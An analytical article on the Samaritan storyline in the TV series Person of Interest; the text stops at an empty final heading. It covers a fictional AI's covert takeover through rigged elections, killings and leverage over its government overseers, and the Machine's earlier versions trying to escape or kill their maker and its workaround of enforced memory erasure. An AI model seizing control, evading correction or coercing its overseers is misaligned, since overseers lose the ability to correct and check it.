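# Samaritan's hidden rule and John Greer's case for obeying a superior intelligence in Person of Interest

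## What are Samaritan, Decima Technologies and John Greer?

*Person of Interest* is an American science-fiction crime drama that aired on CBS from September 22, 2011 to June 21, 2016, with 103 episodes over five seasons. Jonathan Nolan created it, and Greg Plageman was the showrunner. The show's chief antagonist in the later seasons is Samaritan, an artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning an AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. Decima Technologies, a private intelligence firm, steals Samaritan's code, completes the system and then serves it. John Greer, a former British spy, runs Decima and believes people should obey Samaritan because it is wiser than they are.

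Little of this was apparent when the show began in 2011. The early episodes follow Harold Finch, a reclusive billionaire programmer who recruits a former CIA officer named John Reese to stop one murder a week. Motamayor (2026), in *15 Years Ago Today*, recalls that the show at first hardly differed from CBS's other crime series but ended up centered on a cold war between two AIs. The change took years. Katharine Trendacosta, in Gizmodo's *How Person of Interest Became Essential Science Fiction Television*, traces it to the first-season finale. In that episode, after a hacker called Root has kidnapped Finch, the Machine he created begins passing information to Reese through a payphone. Until then the Machine had been a device for starting plots. Abigail Nussbaum, in PopMatters' *This Is the Next World*, highlights the same episode because it reveals that the surveillance footage shown between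 scenes is the Machine's own point of view.

Samaritan, the show's second ASI, enters the story in the eleventh episode of season 3 and comes online in that season's finale, which leaves 35 episodes with it in power. The weekly cases continue throughout, so viewers learn much about its rule in pieces, through one person's troubles at a time. CBS also cut the last season to 13 episodes, and Plageman has acknowledged that a sixth season would have given the last season's events more room.

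### The Machine

Finch built the Machine with his business partner, Nathan Ingram, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, for a secret government operation called Northern Lights. According to *The Machine*, an entry in the fan-written Person of Interest Wiki, it went online on February 24, 2005, and the government paid one dollar for it. The Machine takes in camera footage, phone calls, emails, GPS positions, electronic payments, social media and the databases of agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA). It then gives the Social Security number of somebody who will soon be involved in deadly violence, without showing whether that person is the victim or the killer.

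Numbers connected to terrorism are "relevant", and the Machine slips them into FBI and NSA reports with no sign of where they came from. Numbers connected to ordinary murders are "irrelevant", and Finch programmed the Machine to delete them every night at midnight. Ingram objected and secretly built a back door to the irrelevant list. After Ingram's death, Finch began using the back door, which supplies the weekly cases.

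Finch let out so little because he feared both what people would do with the Machine and the Machine itself. He refused to give it any form of remote access because a hacker could use that to seize control. He and Ingram went through 43 versions. One learned to care about people, and the others tried to escape, to kill Finch or to kill rival versions. Even the version that cared had to erase its memory each night. When Ingram called this cruel, Finch answered that letting it evolve past its code was an "existential risk humanity cannot afford".

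In the second-season episode "Zero Day", Finch discovers that the Machine has got around the restriction by setting up a company under a false identity, where it prints out its memories and has office workers type them back in. Nussbaum regards Finch's treatment of the Machine as terrible abuse of a living, sensitive being, though she grants that he had reason to be afraid.

### Claypool's project and the stolen drives

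Samaritan began as a separate attempt to do the Machine's job. Arthur Claypool, who had studied with Finch and Ingram at MIT, built it at the NSA. He was prouder of how it worked than of what it did, and said that it understood what it was watching. According to Person of Interest Wiki's *Samaritan*, Claypool thought the program "too perfect", so he forced it to delete parts of its own code, which set off evolutionary algorithms (procedures that generate many variants of a program and keep the ones that work). Samaritan went through 360,000 iterations, and ten hours after a reboot it had repaired itself. No chip of the time was fast enough to run it at full power, and Claypool could keep it running for only 30 seconds. The breakthrough came on February 24, 2005, the same day the Machine went online.

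Officials arrived the next day to destroy the work. The story offers several reasons. Finch knows Samaritan as a project that Congress shut down. The officials cited civil liberties, but their unspoken reason was that the Machine had turned out to work. Doux Reviews' *Person of Interest Lethe* (2013) notes Claypool's further claim that the government closed all its surveillance programs in 2005 but kept PRISM as a smokescreen, so that an angry public would not suspect a far more invasive system behind it. PRISM is a real NSA program, which Edward Snowden had exposed about six months before the episode aired. Claypool is dying of a brain tumor by this point and is an unreliable witness. If he is right, though, officials in this story still supported mass surveillance and had picked one system to keep hidden.

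The theft takes up two episodes, "Lethe" (December 17, 2013) and "Aletheia" (January 7, 2014). The Machine gives Claypool's number to Finch, who finds him in a hospital with his memory failing. Vigilance, a violent anti-surveillance group, wants to abduct him. The woman at his bedside, supposedly his wife Diane, wants the same information as Vigilance. When Claypool remembers that Diane is dead, the woman stops pretending. She is Control, the head of Northern Lights, and she threatens to kill either Finch or Claypool unless one of them gives up his ASI.

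Root shoots her way in and frees them. Claypool then admits that he kept two backup drives in a safe-deposit box, and the group reaches the bank just ahead of Vigilance. Locked in the vault with armed men about to blow the door, Finch reveals that he built the Machine and persuades Claypool to smash the drives. But the drives he smashes are replicas, because the bank manager locked in with them is an impostor who has already made the switch. She delivers the real drives to Greer and assures him that everyone with an interest in Samaritan believes they were destroyed. Greer then shoots her. Root finds out about the swap and phones Finch, so his team knows that the code has survived.

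### Decima's rebuild, and how Samaritan ends

Decima went after the Machine before turning to Samaritan. Person of Interest Wiki's *Private Intelligence Agency* describes Decima as a firm in league with China that gathers stolen American data and sells it. In the second season, Greer has a former CIA agent, Kara Stanton, plant a virus on the Defense Department's network, meant to flood the Machine with false data until it resets. After the reset, the Machine rings a payphone, and whoever answers gets full access to it for 24 hours. Root and Reese get that access, and the Machine has already arranged to have its hardware moved somewhere Decima cannot find it.

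Once Greer has Claypool's drives, he no longer needs anyone else's ASI, but he still needs a processor and power to run the code. The processor that Claypool lacked in 2005 now exists as an experimental chip in an NSA laboratory, and Decima obtains it in the episode "/" (also written "Root Path"). A week later, in "Allegiance", a corrupt energy executive turns out to have diverted six missing generators to the United States to power Samaritan. Greer has him killed as well.

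Decima now lacks only the government feeds, the national surveillance data Samaritan needs to monitor the country. It has not managed to steal them, so at the end of season 3 Greer tricks the US government into handing them over. He then supposedly dismantles Decima, but its people carry on as Samaritan's agents.

In ".exe", the second-to-last episode, Finch releases ICE-9, a computer virus that attacks both ASIs, and Greer dies trying to kill him before he can release it. One copy of Samaritan escapes to a satellite in the finale, "return 0". Reese gives his life to send a copy of the Machine after it, and that copy destroys the last of Samaritan and later resumes the Machine's old work. Person of Interest Wiki's *Destruction of Samaritan* dates these events to November 17, 2015 in the story, roughly a year and a half after Samaritan came online.

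### Open and closed systems

Characters and critics call the Machine a closed system and Samaritan an open one. Users of a closed system get only its answer. They cannot inspect the data, follow the reasoning or ask their own questions. According to Nussbaum in PopMatters, an open system gives its operators all the information it gathers and every conclusion it reaches. They can also direct it at a target.

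An official who wants to find a troublesome journalist cannot ask the Machine for help. He would have to wait for it to give out the journalist's number, which it would do only if somebody's life were in danger. With Samaritan, he can name the person he wants. Greer does much the same at the first opportunity, when he has Samaritan search for Finch during a 24-hour trial in New York.

A government has obvious reasons to prefer an open system. According to the Person of Interest Wiki, Greer's pitch is that Samaritan, unlike the Machine, will do what the government tells it. Trendacosta points out in Gizmodo that an open system is also much easier to abuse.

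However, "open" describes only what operators can see and request, not whether the system must obey them. Finch also restricted the Machine's own conduct by limiting its memory and teaching it that no person is worth more than another. Samaritan has no such limits. It also acts earlier than the Machine, which produces a number only when there is a threat. Trendacosta describes Samaritan as going after problems before a threat exists.

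The fifth season shows that an open system can still have limits. Finch rebuilds the damaged Machine as an open system, so his team can question it directly and it can keep its memories. At first it malfunctions badly, mistakes the team for enemies and sends an assassin after Reese. Finch fixes this by reminding it of the people they have saved together, and the open Machine goes back to helping them without trying to govern anyone. (He later closes it again.) Samaritan's openness therefore explains why officials want it and how its operators could misuse it, but it is free to rule because it lacks limits. Nothing in its design prevents it from giving the orders when Greer invites it to.

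### The main characters

Besides Reese, nine people matter most to Samaritan's story.

- John Greer (John Nolan), once a British Army officer and then an MI6 spy, is Decima's director of operations.
- Harold Finch (Michael Emerson) built the Machine and leads the small team that acts on its numbers.
- Root (Amy Acker), whose real name is Samantha Groves, goes from kidnapping Finch to working beside him as the Machine's "analog interface", the human being through whom it speaks.
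- Sameen Shaw (Sarah Shahi) killed terrorism suspects for the government without knowing that their names came from the Machine, and joined Finch after her employers betrayed her.
- Ross Garrison (John Doman) is the US senator who oversees Northern Lights.
- Control (Camryn Manheim) runs Northern Lights from inside a military intelligence unit and later becomes Samaritan's unwitting figurehead in government.
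- Martine Rousseau (Cara Buono), a former United Nations investigator, hunts Finch's team on Samaritan's behalf.
- Jeremy Lambert (Julian Ovenden) is Greer's right-hand man.
- Gabriel Hayward (Oakes Fegley), a young boy, is Samaritan's analog interface, as Root is the Machine's.

### Soft takeover, power concentration and successionism

Several terms used in writing about real AI apply to what Greer sets in motion. A *soft takeover* means gaining lasting control of a society through its institutions and information, without open conquest. *Power concentration* means that very few hands, human or machine, come to hold decisive power without effective checks. *Successionism* is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence.

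None of these implies the others. A soft takeover could leave a few people in charge, with the AI as their tool. Someone may also expect machines to end up ruling, and even help bring that about, without believing that they ought to replace us.

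## How does Decima get the government to switch Samaritan on?

Greer's plan takes place over the last four episodes of season 3 and depends on the government having just lost the Machine. In the episode before, Peter Collier, the leader of Vigilance, releases a secret budget that exposes Northern Lights. Senator Garrison denies everything to reporters, then advises Control to end the program. Control objects that this will leave the country unprotected, but she shuts it down. The Machine sends its terrorism numbers to Root instead, so somebody is still stopping attacks, but the government is no longer involved.

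### The offer to Garrison

In "Death Benefit" (April 15, 2014), Greer meets Garrison at an art museum, shows that he knows all about Northern Lights and offers a replacement. According to Person of Interest Wiki's *Death Benefit*, he says that the Machine "spoke but never listened", whereas Samaritan "not only listens but obeys" and can find anyone on request. Garrison replies that another surveillance system would be too controversial so soon after the scandal, but Greer says he can deal with the opposition.

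Decima has already been feeding insider stock tips to Congressman Roger McCourt, and in return he is to fast-track the legislation it needs. McCourt heads the House Rules Committee, which can speed a bill along or block it, and he is known as a critic of government surveillance.

Garrison's colleagues still refuse, so Greer proposes a demonstration. He offers to deliver a terrorist in exchange for 24 hours of the NSA's feeds for New York City, and promises "No guns, no police, just information". While Garrison hesitates, McCourt phones to say the legislation will pass smoothly through his committee, and Garrison agrees to the test. Greer returns to a Decima warehouse, where his technician, Virgil, is bringing Samaritan online. Greer's first order is to find Harold Finch.

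### The 24-hour trial

"Beta" (April 29, 2014) follows the test. Samaritan's "dominant mandate" is to help the government eliminate threats to national security, and its "auxiliary mandate" is to eliminate threats to itself, including Finch and his team. The A.V. Club's review notes that barely five minutes of the episode go to the dominant mandate.

About four hours in, Garrison visits the warehouse and complains that it looks unprofessional. Virgil shows him probable terrorists, sorted into categories and tracked by GPS. Garrison leaves, and Greer goes back to hunting Finch, whom he wants to catch before finishing the official test, according to Nice Girls TV's *PERSON OF INTEREST RECAP*.

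Samaritan cannot find Finch, so Virgil suggests looking for the person closest to him. This turns up Grace Hendricks, his former fiancée, who thinks he died in a ferry bombing in 2010. Reese and Shaw reach her first and take her to a police station, but Decima's men ram their car as they leave and abduct her. Finch gives himself up the next morning in exchange for her. Minutes before the deadline, Garrison watches the arrest of the terrorist Greer had promised him, and says he will be in touch once he has verified the findings.

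Garrison can verify that Samaritan has found a terrorist, but he can't tell from this that Greer also used the feeds to track down and kidnap a woman who had done nothing wrong. In the test, he also sees only a very good search tool, while the system he later approves can think for itself. io9's *Finch’s Greatest Vulnerability, on Person of Interest* recounts that Virgil wonders during the test whether to switch on Samaritan's higher reasoning, and Greer tells him they lack the hardware. The hardware is in containers aboard a ship at the docks, whose crew somebody has killed with botulinum toxin. Root finds it and steals seven servers, but Decima has plenty left.

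### What each side thinks it is getting

In "A House Divided", Garrison comes back ready to buy Samaritan, but Greer refuses to sell. According to Person of Interest Wiki, his terms are that the government supplies the NSA feeds, while Decima keeps control of the system and passes back critical information. Garrison objects that he would be giving away data that Decima would then sell back to him. Greer answers that the arrangement gives the government plausible deniability, since Decima can take the blame if there is another civil liberties scandal. He then asks whether Garrison would rather let the country crumble.

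Garrison reasonably believes that he is hiring a contractor. He would get back the kind of intelligence he lost with Northern Lights, and someone else would be responsible for how it was collected.

Control is harder to persuade because she regards Samaritan as government property that Greer stole from her. TV Tropes quotes her saying that she dislikes "having to pay for something that belongs to me". Garrison offers her the trial results and the prospect of an open system that she could question, which she could never do with the Machine. She distrusts Greer, not Samaritan, which she sees as a better tool for the work she already does.

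Greer, who is holding Finch in an empty office building, tells him in the same episode that he has no intention of controlling Samaritan. Even his offer to take the blame was probably bait. TV Tropes points out that Decima soon ceases to exist as a business, which leaves nobody to blame. When Garrison asks in the first episode of season 4 who is now accountable for Samaritan, Greer contemplates having him killed. Samaritan replies "Not yet", according to Person of Interest Wiki's *Ross Garrison*.

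### Vigilance, a manufactured threat

Garrison and Control still have to persuade Manuel Rivera, a presidential adviser, who says the President will not risk another surveillance scandal. Control tells him that Northern Lights stopped a terrorist attack near his children's school a year earlier. She then hands him intelligence that Vigilance is planning something big within 24 hours. Nobody knows the target, and she argues that they need Samaritan to find it. Rivera agrees to read the file.

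Control means every word of this. She does not know that Greer created Vigilance.

He did so in 2010, and flashbacks in the last two episodes show how. Peter Brandt, who hopes to go to law school, watches FBI agents arrest his brother Jesse, a recovering alcoholic two years sober, on a national security warrant. The evidence is photographs of Jesse meeting Aziz, whose cousin belongs to a terrorist group. Jesse kills himself in jail. After the funeral, Aziz tells Peter that Jesse had been sponsoring him in Alcoholics Anonymous. Peter takes this to the prosecutor's office, where a guard throws him out. Then he gets a text from an unknown sender, asking if he wants to know what really happened to his brother.

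Person of Interest Wiki's *Deus Ex Machina* describes how Peter is then recruited. Kidnappers leave him in a metal storage container with a computer, and someone tells him through the screen that an insurgency against people who use surveillance as a weapon needs a leader. If he accepts, he will take the name Peter Collier. Two years later, the same sender tells him that Vigilance must do more, and he moves from taking down street cameras to targeting people.

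Collier's grievance was real, because the government had ruined his innocent brother on the basis of surveillance. Greer only had to find Collier and give him followers. Doux Reviews' *Person of Interest* review of the finale points out, as a clue, that a group devoted to privacy somehow knew exactly whom to contact and how.

How closely Greer steered the group afterwards is less clear. Person of Interest Wiki's *Vigilance* gives the group's purpose as shutting down the Machine and forcing the government to hand Decima its feeds. But Decima did not have Samaritan's code in 2010, and Vigilance later came close to ruining the scheme. Its members attacked the bank that held Claypool's drives and then tried to keep Decima from getting the NSA's experimental chip. Collier plainly thought Decima was an enemy. Greer most likely started a violent movement and nudged it when he needed to, without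 directing each operation. Vigilance still did what he wanted. It exposed Northern Lights, which ended the government's use of the Machine, and then served as the threat that only Samaritan could meet.

### The trial and the bomb

Vigilance carries out its plan to black out New York. Under cover of the blackout, Collier's men storm the hotel where Control is meeting Rivera and an NSA general. They kill the general and take the other two prisoner. They also seize Greer, Garrison and Finch at Decima's office. Collier then puts the US government on trial.

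Collier holds the trial in an old post office, with a defense lawyer and jurors he has brought in at gunpoint. When Rivera refuses to cooperate, Collier shoots him. Garrison blames Control, who refuses to confirm anything, and the jury finds her guilty. Finch saves her life by announcing that he built the Machine. He testifies that it had stopped 54 terrorist attacks and saved an estimated 4,000 lives by the time he handed it over.

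Collier believes that 12 million people are watching, according to a synopsis on IMDb. The only viewer is in a Decima office. Vigilance was transmitting with equipment from Rylatech, a company that Decima had infiltrated. MetaFilter's *Person of Interest* (2025) explains that Decima rigged the servers to show an audience of millions. TV Tropes' *Recap / Person Of Interest S 03 E 23* lists hints that something is wrong. Detective Fusco, an ally of Finch's team who is out in the city that night, has heard of no broadcast, and the news is covering only the blackout. Greer's large security detail vanished just before Vigilance captured him, and he smirks throughout the trial even though Collier has a shotgun.

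The security detail reappears, kills most of Collier's men and frees the defendants. Greer offers Garrison and Control an escort back to Washington. After they leave, he explains himself to Collier and Finch on a nearby rooftop. He says the Machine did its job too well and politicians had forgotten how bad things could be. TVLine's *Person Of Interest Finale Recap* (2014) quotes his remedy, a "fresh atrocity". He tells them he "needed a devil" to bring his god into being.

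A large bomb in the courthouse basement is wired to explode when the power comes back on. Hersh, Control's field agent, has found it and keeps trying to disarm it after being shot several times. When the power returns, the explosion kills him along with police officers, members of Vigilance and others in and around the building. Greer has Collier shot and would have Finch shot too, but Reese gets there in time.

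Garrison calls Greer to say that Samaritan can be running within the hour. io9's *Person of Interest Shows Us What Techno-Fascism Really Looks Like* places Garrison's approval earlier, within minutes of the rescue, but TVLine, IMDb and the wiki all place it after the bomb, which also fits Greer's plan.

By then Garrison has seen why the government might want Samaritan. Vigilance kidnapped him and murdered a presidential adviser in front of him, and Greer's men rescued him. He doesn't know that Greer was behind Vigilance, and Greer is getting rid of the witnesses who could tell him. Collier is dead, and over the following hours police and Decima agents use Samaritan's tracking to kill the rest of Vigilance. Finch knows the truth but has to go into hiding.

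The officials can't easily check on Samaritan itself either. Decima runs it, so whatever they learn about it comes from Decima, and they have shut down the only other system they could have checked it against. The secrecy that appealed to Garrison also makes it hard for him to demand an inspection, because he wants to be able to say he knew nothing about the program.

### The refusal to kill McCourt

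During the trial, Root and Shaw are inside one of Samaritan's data centers in New Jersey. Shaw wants to blow it up, but Root says there are many more like it around the world. Instead, they install the seven stolen servers, which Root's hackers have altered so Samaritan will ignore seven people under new identities. Afterward, Root tells Finch that any chance of stopping Samaritan "ended when we didn't kill the congressman".

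In "Death Benefit", the Machine gives Finch McCourt's number. Finch and Reese assume that Decima or Vigilance wants McCourt dead, so they abduct him for his own safety. Then they find orders to protect him on a captured Decima agent's phone. Reese works out that he himself is the danger to McCourt, and that the Machine has sent them to kill him. Doux Reviews (2014) wonders how Finch's research on McCourt could have missed so much corruption.

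Finch tries to talk McCourt out of the deal, then to buy him out of it. McCourt won't budge. People want protection, he says, and "they just don't want to know how". (Finch tells Reese the same thing in the first episode.)

Reese wants to kill McCourt. He argues that government agents, including himself and Shaw, always killed the terrorists whose numbers the Machine supplied, and that one death now could save a great many people. He also reminds Finch of Joss Carter, a police detective and friend who died after the team spared the wrong man. Shaw likes saving people, but she says they have managed it only by trusting the Machine, and they should trust it about McCourt too. Finch replies that McCourt is a corrupt pawn, not a terrorist, and that if the Machine now wants murder, "that's a place I can't go". Reese walks into McCourt's room with his gun drawn but lets him live.

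The wiki compares this to the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to divert a runaway train so that it kills one person instead of five. But the person at the switch can see the five people on the track, while Finch's team has only a Social Security number and a guess about what it means. They would be killing a man because a superior intelligence apparently wanted it, without hearing its reasons. Finch had good reason to refuse, even if the Machine was right.

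The consequences still count heavily against him. McCourt's phone call gets Greer his trial, which leads to the bombing and everything after it. Doux Reviews counts dozens of innocent people dead by the end of the season and lets viewers judge for themselves. But I would not treat Root's claim that McCourt's death would have stopped Samaritan as certain.

Killing McCourt might only have delayed Samaritan, since Greer had been preparing for four years and could have bribed somebody else, and in the finale Garrison releases the feeds in reaction to a bombing.

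Mark Watches (2017) considers Finch's refusal consistent with everything he has stood for. Finch partly abandons that position in the next episode, when Greer is holding Grace. He asks Reese and Shaw to avoid violence if they can, but to "kill them all" if Decima harms her.

### Greer hands over command

Samaritan comes online at the end of the season 3 finale, "Deus Ex Machina" (May 13, 2014). The writers had considered saving its activation for the end of season 4, Nolan told Roffman (2014) in *PERSON OF INTEREST Season 3 Finale Post-Mortem*. Samaritan has its full faculties and access to the national feeds, and Greer wishes it good morning. It asks, "What are your commands?" Greer replies that it is "quite the other way around" and asks, "what, my dear Samaritan, are your commands for us?" The episode ends with "Calculating response" on the screen.

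Until this exchange, people have chosen Samaritan's goals. Greer told it to look for Finch, and Garrison cooperated in return for the hunt for terrorists. Now Samaritan chooses the goals and Decima's people carry them out. Person of Interest Wiki says the change gives Samaritan control over its human agents and lets it form and act on its own ideals. The A.V. Club's *Person Of Interest* review of the finale finds this the most unsettling thing in the show, because Greer has killed countless people to create something that can tell him what to do.

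At that moment, Greer gives Samaritan the control that Decima had insisted on keeping when it bargained with Senator Garrison. Samaritan already has data, hardware and legal authority. Garrison still thinks he has hired a contractor that runs a machine, and nobody tells him that the contractor now works for the machine.

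## How does Samaritan govern without the public noticing?

Samaritan never announces that it is in charge. For most of season 4 (September 2014 to May 2015), it works through existing institutions, including a state election, a charity, several companies and the government's own counterterrorism program. The people who run them keep their titles, and many don't know that an artificial superintelligence is behind the money or instructions they receive.

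Samaritan occasionally makes a show of its power, but only to impress someone in particular, such as the Machine or a White House official. Everyone else feels the effects without learning the cause.

### The governor's election

"Prophets" (October 21, 2014) shows Samaritan taking over a public office from start to finish. Simon Lee is the pollster for New York governor James Murray's reelection campaign. Lee predicts that Murray will win by 52 to 48, but Murray loses to Michelle Perez by the same margin. Murray accepts the result, and his campaign manager punches Lee.

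Lee has never called an election wrong before, so he looks for the mistake. According to Gizmodo's *Person of Interest Delivers One of the Most Disturbing Episodes Ever*, he finds that thousands of votes seem to have vanished and that the exit polls are wildly out of line with the count. Thousands of the campaign's calls reminding its voters to vote had also met a busy signal. Samaritan seems to have kept some of Murray's supporters at home and erased the votes of others. Anyone who noticed only a jammed phone line or a bad exit poll could blame an ordinary fault, but Lee is dangerous to Samaritan because he has all the figures and trusts his own forecast.

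Samaritan first tries to kill Lee without using an agent. When Lee takes his complaint to the state Board of Elections, an employee who has just been fired arrives with a gun to kill the election commissioner. Shaw, who has been following Lee, shoots the man in the knees. TV Tropes' *Prophets* explains that Samaritan knew he was unstable and arranged for the board to fire him, so that he would attack while Lee was meeting the man who had fired him. Had this worked, Lee would have looked like a bystander to the police, who would have had a gunman with an obvious motive and no knowledge of Samaritan's role.

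The attack makes Root realize that Samaritan rigged the election. Finch assumes that Samaritan wanted Perez to win. He and Root discover that Perez worked as an escort 20 years earlier, and they try to blackmail her into resigning. When Martine Rousseau appears at Perez's celebration, they think Martine is there for Lee, who has come to confront the governor-elect. Then Perez collapses and dies, apparently of an allergic reaction.

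According to Gizmodo and TV Tropes, Samaritan's real candidate was Perez's running mate, Nick Dawson, who becomes governor in her place. This indirect method also makes the plot harder to uncover. Anyone who suspected fraud would start with Perez because she won, but she is dead, and Dawson appears to owe his position to a medical accident.

Greer visits Dawson to offer his services, and Dawson is soon repeating Greer's words on television. Dawson doesn't need to know about Samaritan for this to work. He has a job he could hardly have expected and an adviser who tells him what to say.

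Greer then tells Martine that Samaritan has put 58 candidates into office around the country. According to Gizmodo, he says they have "no guts or backbone" and that the plan was Samaritan's idea, because "Humanity must be carefully governed." Greer's figure is for rigged elections, and there is no sign that the other 57 all involved a murder, though TV Tropes takes him to mean that Samaritan repeated the New York scheme 57 times.

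The A.V. Club sees a flaw in the plan because Samaritan now depends on politicians, and people aren't very dependable. Samaritan seems to have allowed for that by picking weak politicians. It has also shown, with Perez, that it can remove an elected official without anyone suspecting a crime.

### Saving Simon Lee

With Perez dead, Samaritan sends Martine after Lee. Finch's team tries to guide him to safety without his knowledge, using a "shadow map" of the places in New York that surveillance cameras don't cover. The Machine, which can no longer risk speaking to Root directly, has hidden the map in an infomercial.

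Lee, now frightened, hides in a hotel. Finch cuts the cables to the cameras and disconnects the Internet in Lee's room, but Lee borrows a maid's phone and calls 911. Finch breaks the connection just after Lee gives his name, which is enough for Samaritan to find him. Martine arrives and kills a receptionist for being slow to answer a question. Root draws Martine's fire and is shot twice, while Reese and Shaw get Lee away.

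This only delays Samaritan, which will keep looking for Lee as long as he insists that somebody stole the election. Finch visits Lee under a false name and uses data that he and Shaw have faked to convince him that his forecast was wrong. Finch also destroys the evidence of the rigging. Lee decides that he has had some kind of mental breakdown and retracts his claim of a conspiracy, so Samaritan stops classing him as a threat.

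Lee survives, but he has lost faith in the work he was best at, and people will remember his public mistake. Finch has also completed Samaritan's cover-up, because the one outsider who had detected the fraud now believes the result was genuine, and the proof is gone. Finch had little choice. He could not protect Lee from a system that watches the whole country, and telling him the truth would have put him in a worse position. Later in the season, in "Search and Destroy", Reese wants to tell another of Samaritan's targets, Sulaiman Khan, what is really happening, and argues that Khan "is not Simon Lee", according to Person of Interest Wiki's *Simon Lee*.

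### The governor's grant

Samaritan uses Dawson, the new governor, in "Honor Among Thieves" (November 11, 2014). Dawson gives $12 million to OTPS, a nonprofit that wants to give every student in New York a tablet. Gizmodo's *Person of Interest Goes from Whimsy to Darkness in 50 Minutes* compares OTPS to One Laptop per Child, a real project to supply cheap computers to children. OTPS makes its tablets in a factory full of 3D printers.

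To an outsider, the project looks like a governor supporting education. Its founder, Jared Wilkins, wants to do some good and, according to TV Tropes' *Honor Among Thieves*, knows nothing about Samaritan. But if the project succeeds, software that Samaritan appears to have influenced will be in the home of every schoolchild in the state, and their parents will be grateful for it.

Samaritan's purpose for the tablets is uncertain. Gizmodo guesses that it would use them to spy on children and their families and to control what the children read. TV Tropes suggests that Samaritan may be a well-meaning dictator. Finch is reminded of a ruler who built schools so that people would love him (Mussolini according to Gizmodo, Castro according to TV Tropes). On that view, the schooling could be excellent and still serve Samaritan's purposes.

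Finch and Root decide to stop the project. Root takes a job as the nanny of Wilkins's son, then steals a woman's identity to get into the building and shut off the cameras. Finch goes in as a janitor and releases a worm, a program that spreads between computers on its own. The worm makes the printers overheat, and the overheating printers destroy the building.

Finch dislikes what they have done, and the justification for it is weak. He has found perhaps one suspicious line of code in the tablets' operating system. Gizmodo points out that if the Machine defeated Samaritan, the tablets would have been purely beneficial. Since nobody outside the conflict knows about Samaritan, the only crime outsiders could see is an attack on a charity for schoolchildren.

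### Recruitment by puzzle

Samaritan also needs skilled people, and in "Nautilus" (September 30, 2014) it finds them with a game. Claire Mahoney, a brilliant young mathematician whose parents died the year before, is following a trail around New York, solving puzzles marked with a nautilus shell. One is a Bongard problem, in which the player works out the rule that separates two sets of pictures. Finch and Shaw catch a man who puts out the clues, but he doesn't know who is paying him. When Finch tries to trace the source by computer, the source starts tracing him. He destroys the computer and realizes that Samaritan is running the game.

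Players select themselves without knowing what they are applying for. Claire keeps playing after cars nearly hit her and after Finch begs her to stop. Such behavior could help an employer identify obedient and very determined people.

Samaritan also uses the game to get rid of a competitor. Claire has stolen files from Silverpool, a private military company that is developing its own network for detecting threats, and its men are trying to kill her. They corner her on a rooftop at the last stage of the game, where snipers shoot the men. Samaritan then contacts her on a cellphone, promises to protect her and calls her an asset. Next it leaks the files, which expose war crimes, to the press, and the scandal ends Silverpool's project. Newspaper readers learn about the crimes but not why the files were leaked.

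Claire returns in "Q&A" (February 17, 2015), after working as a programmer for Decima. She contacts Finch through a new Nautilus game and tells him she fled when she learned her work had killed civilians. A Samaritan sniper has just shot her, which makes her story more convincing. She offers Finch some of Samaritan's source code and wants him to open it on his laptop.

It is a trap. When Finch becomes suspicious, Claire pulls a gun and takes him to a school that Samaritan runs, hoping its achievements will persuade him to join. He refuses, and Root rescues him, but Claire gets away with the laptop. She seems to be a sincere convert, and she wants Finch to see the good that Samaritan does, as she must have.

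### Buying companies

Samaritan gets into private business in an ordinary way, by investing. In "Pretenders" (October 28, 2014), Finch goes to a conference in Hong Kong and befriends Elizabeth Bridges, who owns a small technology company. He has paid a thief to rob them both so that he can install spyware on her laptop before returning it. Bridges then phones a potential investor, who is working for Samaritan. The operative tells Greer that Samaritan is acquiring shares in companies all over the world.

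Bridges has no reason to be wary of an investor offering money to a small company that needs it. But a shareholder with enough stock can influence what a company builds and who gets its data, without stealing anything. Finch sees the danger only because he already knows about Samaritan, and he responds by deceiving Bridges as well.

In "Q&A", the company Fetch & Retrieve runs VAL, an algorithm that is supposed to help users with their questions. Anna Mueller, an employee, discovers that VAL encouraged a depressed man to kill himself, which he did, and gave similar advice to others. The chief technology officer, Calvin Mazer, had altered VAL to target people with depression, gambling problems or debts for the benefit of advertisers. Reese rescues Mueller from the men Mazer sent after her, and the police arrest Mazer.

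One of the show's weekly cases would normally end there. Instead, Greer arrives to meet with the company as an investor. Mazer corrupted VAL out of greed, apparently without Samaritan's help. But a program that can identify vulnerable people and influence what they do would be useful to Samaritan too, and the company now needs a new backer.

### Control loses control

The government still believes it is using Samaritan to catch terrorists. In "Honor Among Thieves", Devon Grice, one of Control's field agents, complains to his partner that they used to receive numbers "to investigate" and now receive numbers "to kill". The agents know the new source of the numbers only as an improved research department. While they are chasing a stolen supply of the deadly Marburg virus, their orders change from destroying it to securing it, and nobody will tell Grice why.

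An agent who kills a suspect without investigating him will probably never learn whether the accusation was true. "Control-Alt-Delete" (January 13, 2015) shows how this ignorance helps Samaritan. Control watches from the White House operations room as her agents kill three suspected terrorists in Detroit. A fourth, Yasin Said, escapes. When she asks to see what is on his computer, Samaritan refuses.

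Gizmodo's *Person of Interest Shows Us Why Stephen Hawking Is Worried About AI* recounts that when she insists, Samaritan's representative switches the system off and won't restore it unless she gives up the hard drive and continues the killings. Senator Garrison orders Greer to provide access, but Greer refuses him too, gloating that they can have the car but not the keys to drive it. They give in because they have no other source of intelligence.

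Control then tries to get around Samaritan. She sends Grice and another agent after the laptop, but it overheats and bursts into flames when they get hold of it. She receives a message to stop investigating. She orders the agents to keep going, but finds that Samaritan's representative has already given them a different assignment.

Control goes after Said herself. On the way, Reese and Root kidnap her because they think she knows where Shaw is. Finch tells her about a gunfight a week earlier between his team and Samaritan's operatives at the New York Stock Exchange, which she had heard nothing about.

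When Control catches Said outside Toronto, he tells her that he won the Nautilus game and that he and his friends then wrote software for an anonymous company, which they thought was a secretive startup. Samaritan has apparently labeled them terrorists now that it has finished with them. Control kills him anyway, but afterward she visits the stock exchange and finds fresh paint covering the damage from the gunfight.

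By this point the government is killing former workers for Samaritan, believing that it is fighting terrorism. Control can order a killing but can't find out what the victim did. She has always trusted information from a hidden source, so a list of names with no explanation seems normal to her.

Samaritan, meanwhile, has started to bypass her. It sends Gabriel, the young boy who speaks for it, to ask the White House chief of staff, Mike Richelli, for a meeting with the President. Richelli doesn't take the child seriously until Gabriel predicts exactly where the market and Richelli's own portfolio will close that day. The figures prove correct, and Gabriel returns to demand the meeting again.

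The introduction is clever because Richelli will probably conclude that whoever sent the boy can predict the future. But Samaritan has just caused a market crash, and it may have moved prices to match the forecast. Richelli can't tell whether he has seen a prediction or manipulation. Either would be a reason to take Samaritan seriously, but only a real prediction would be a reason to trust its judgment.

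### Two days in New York

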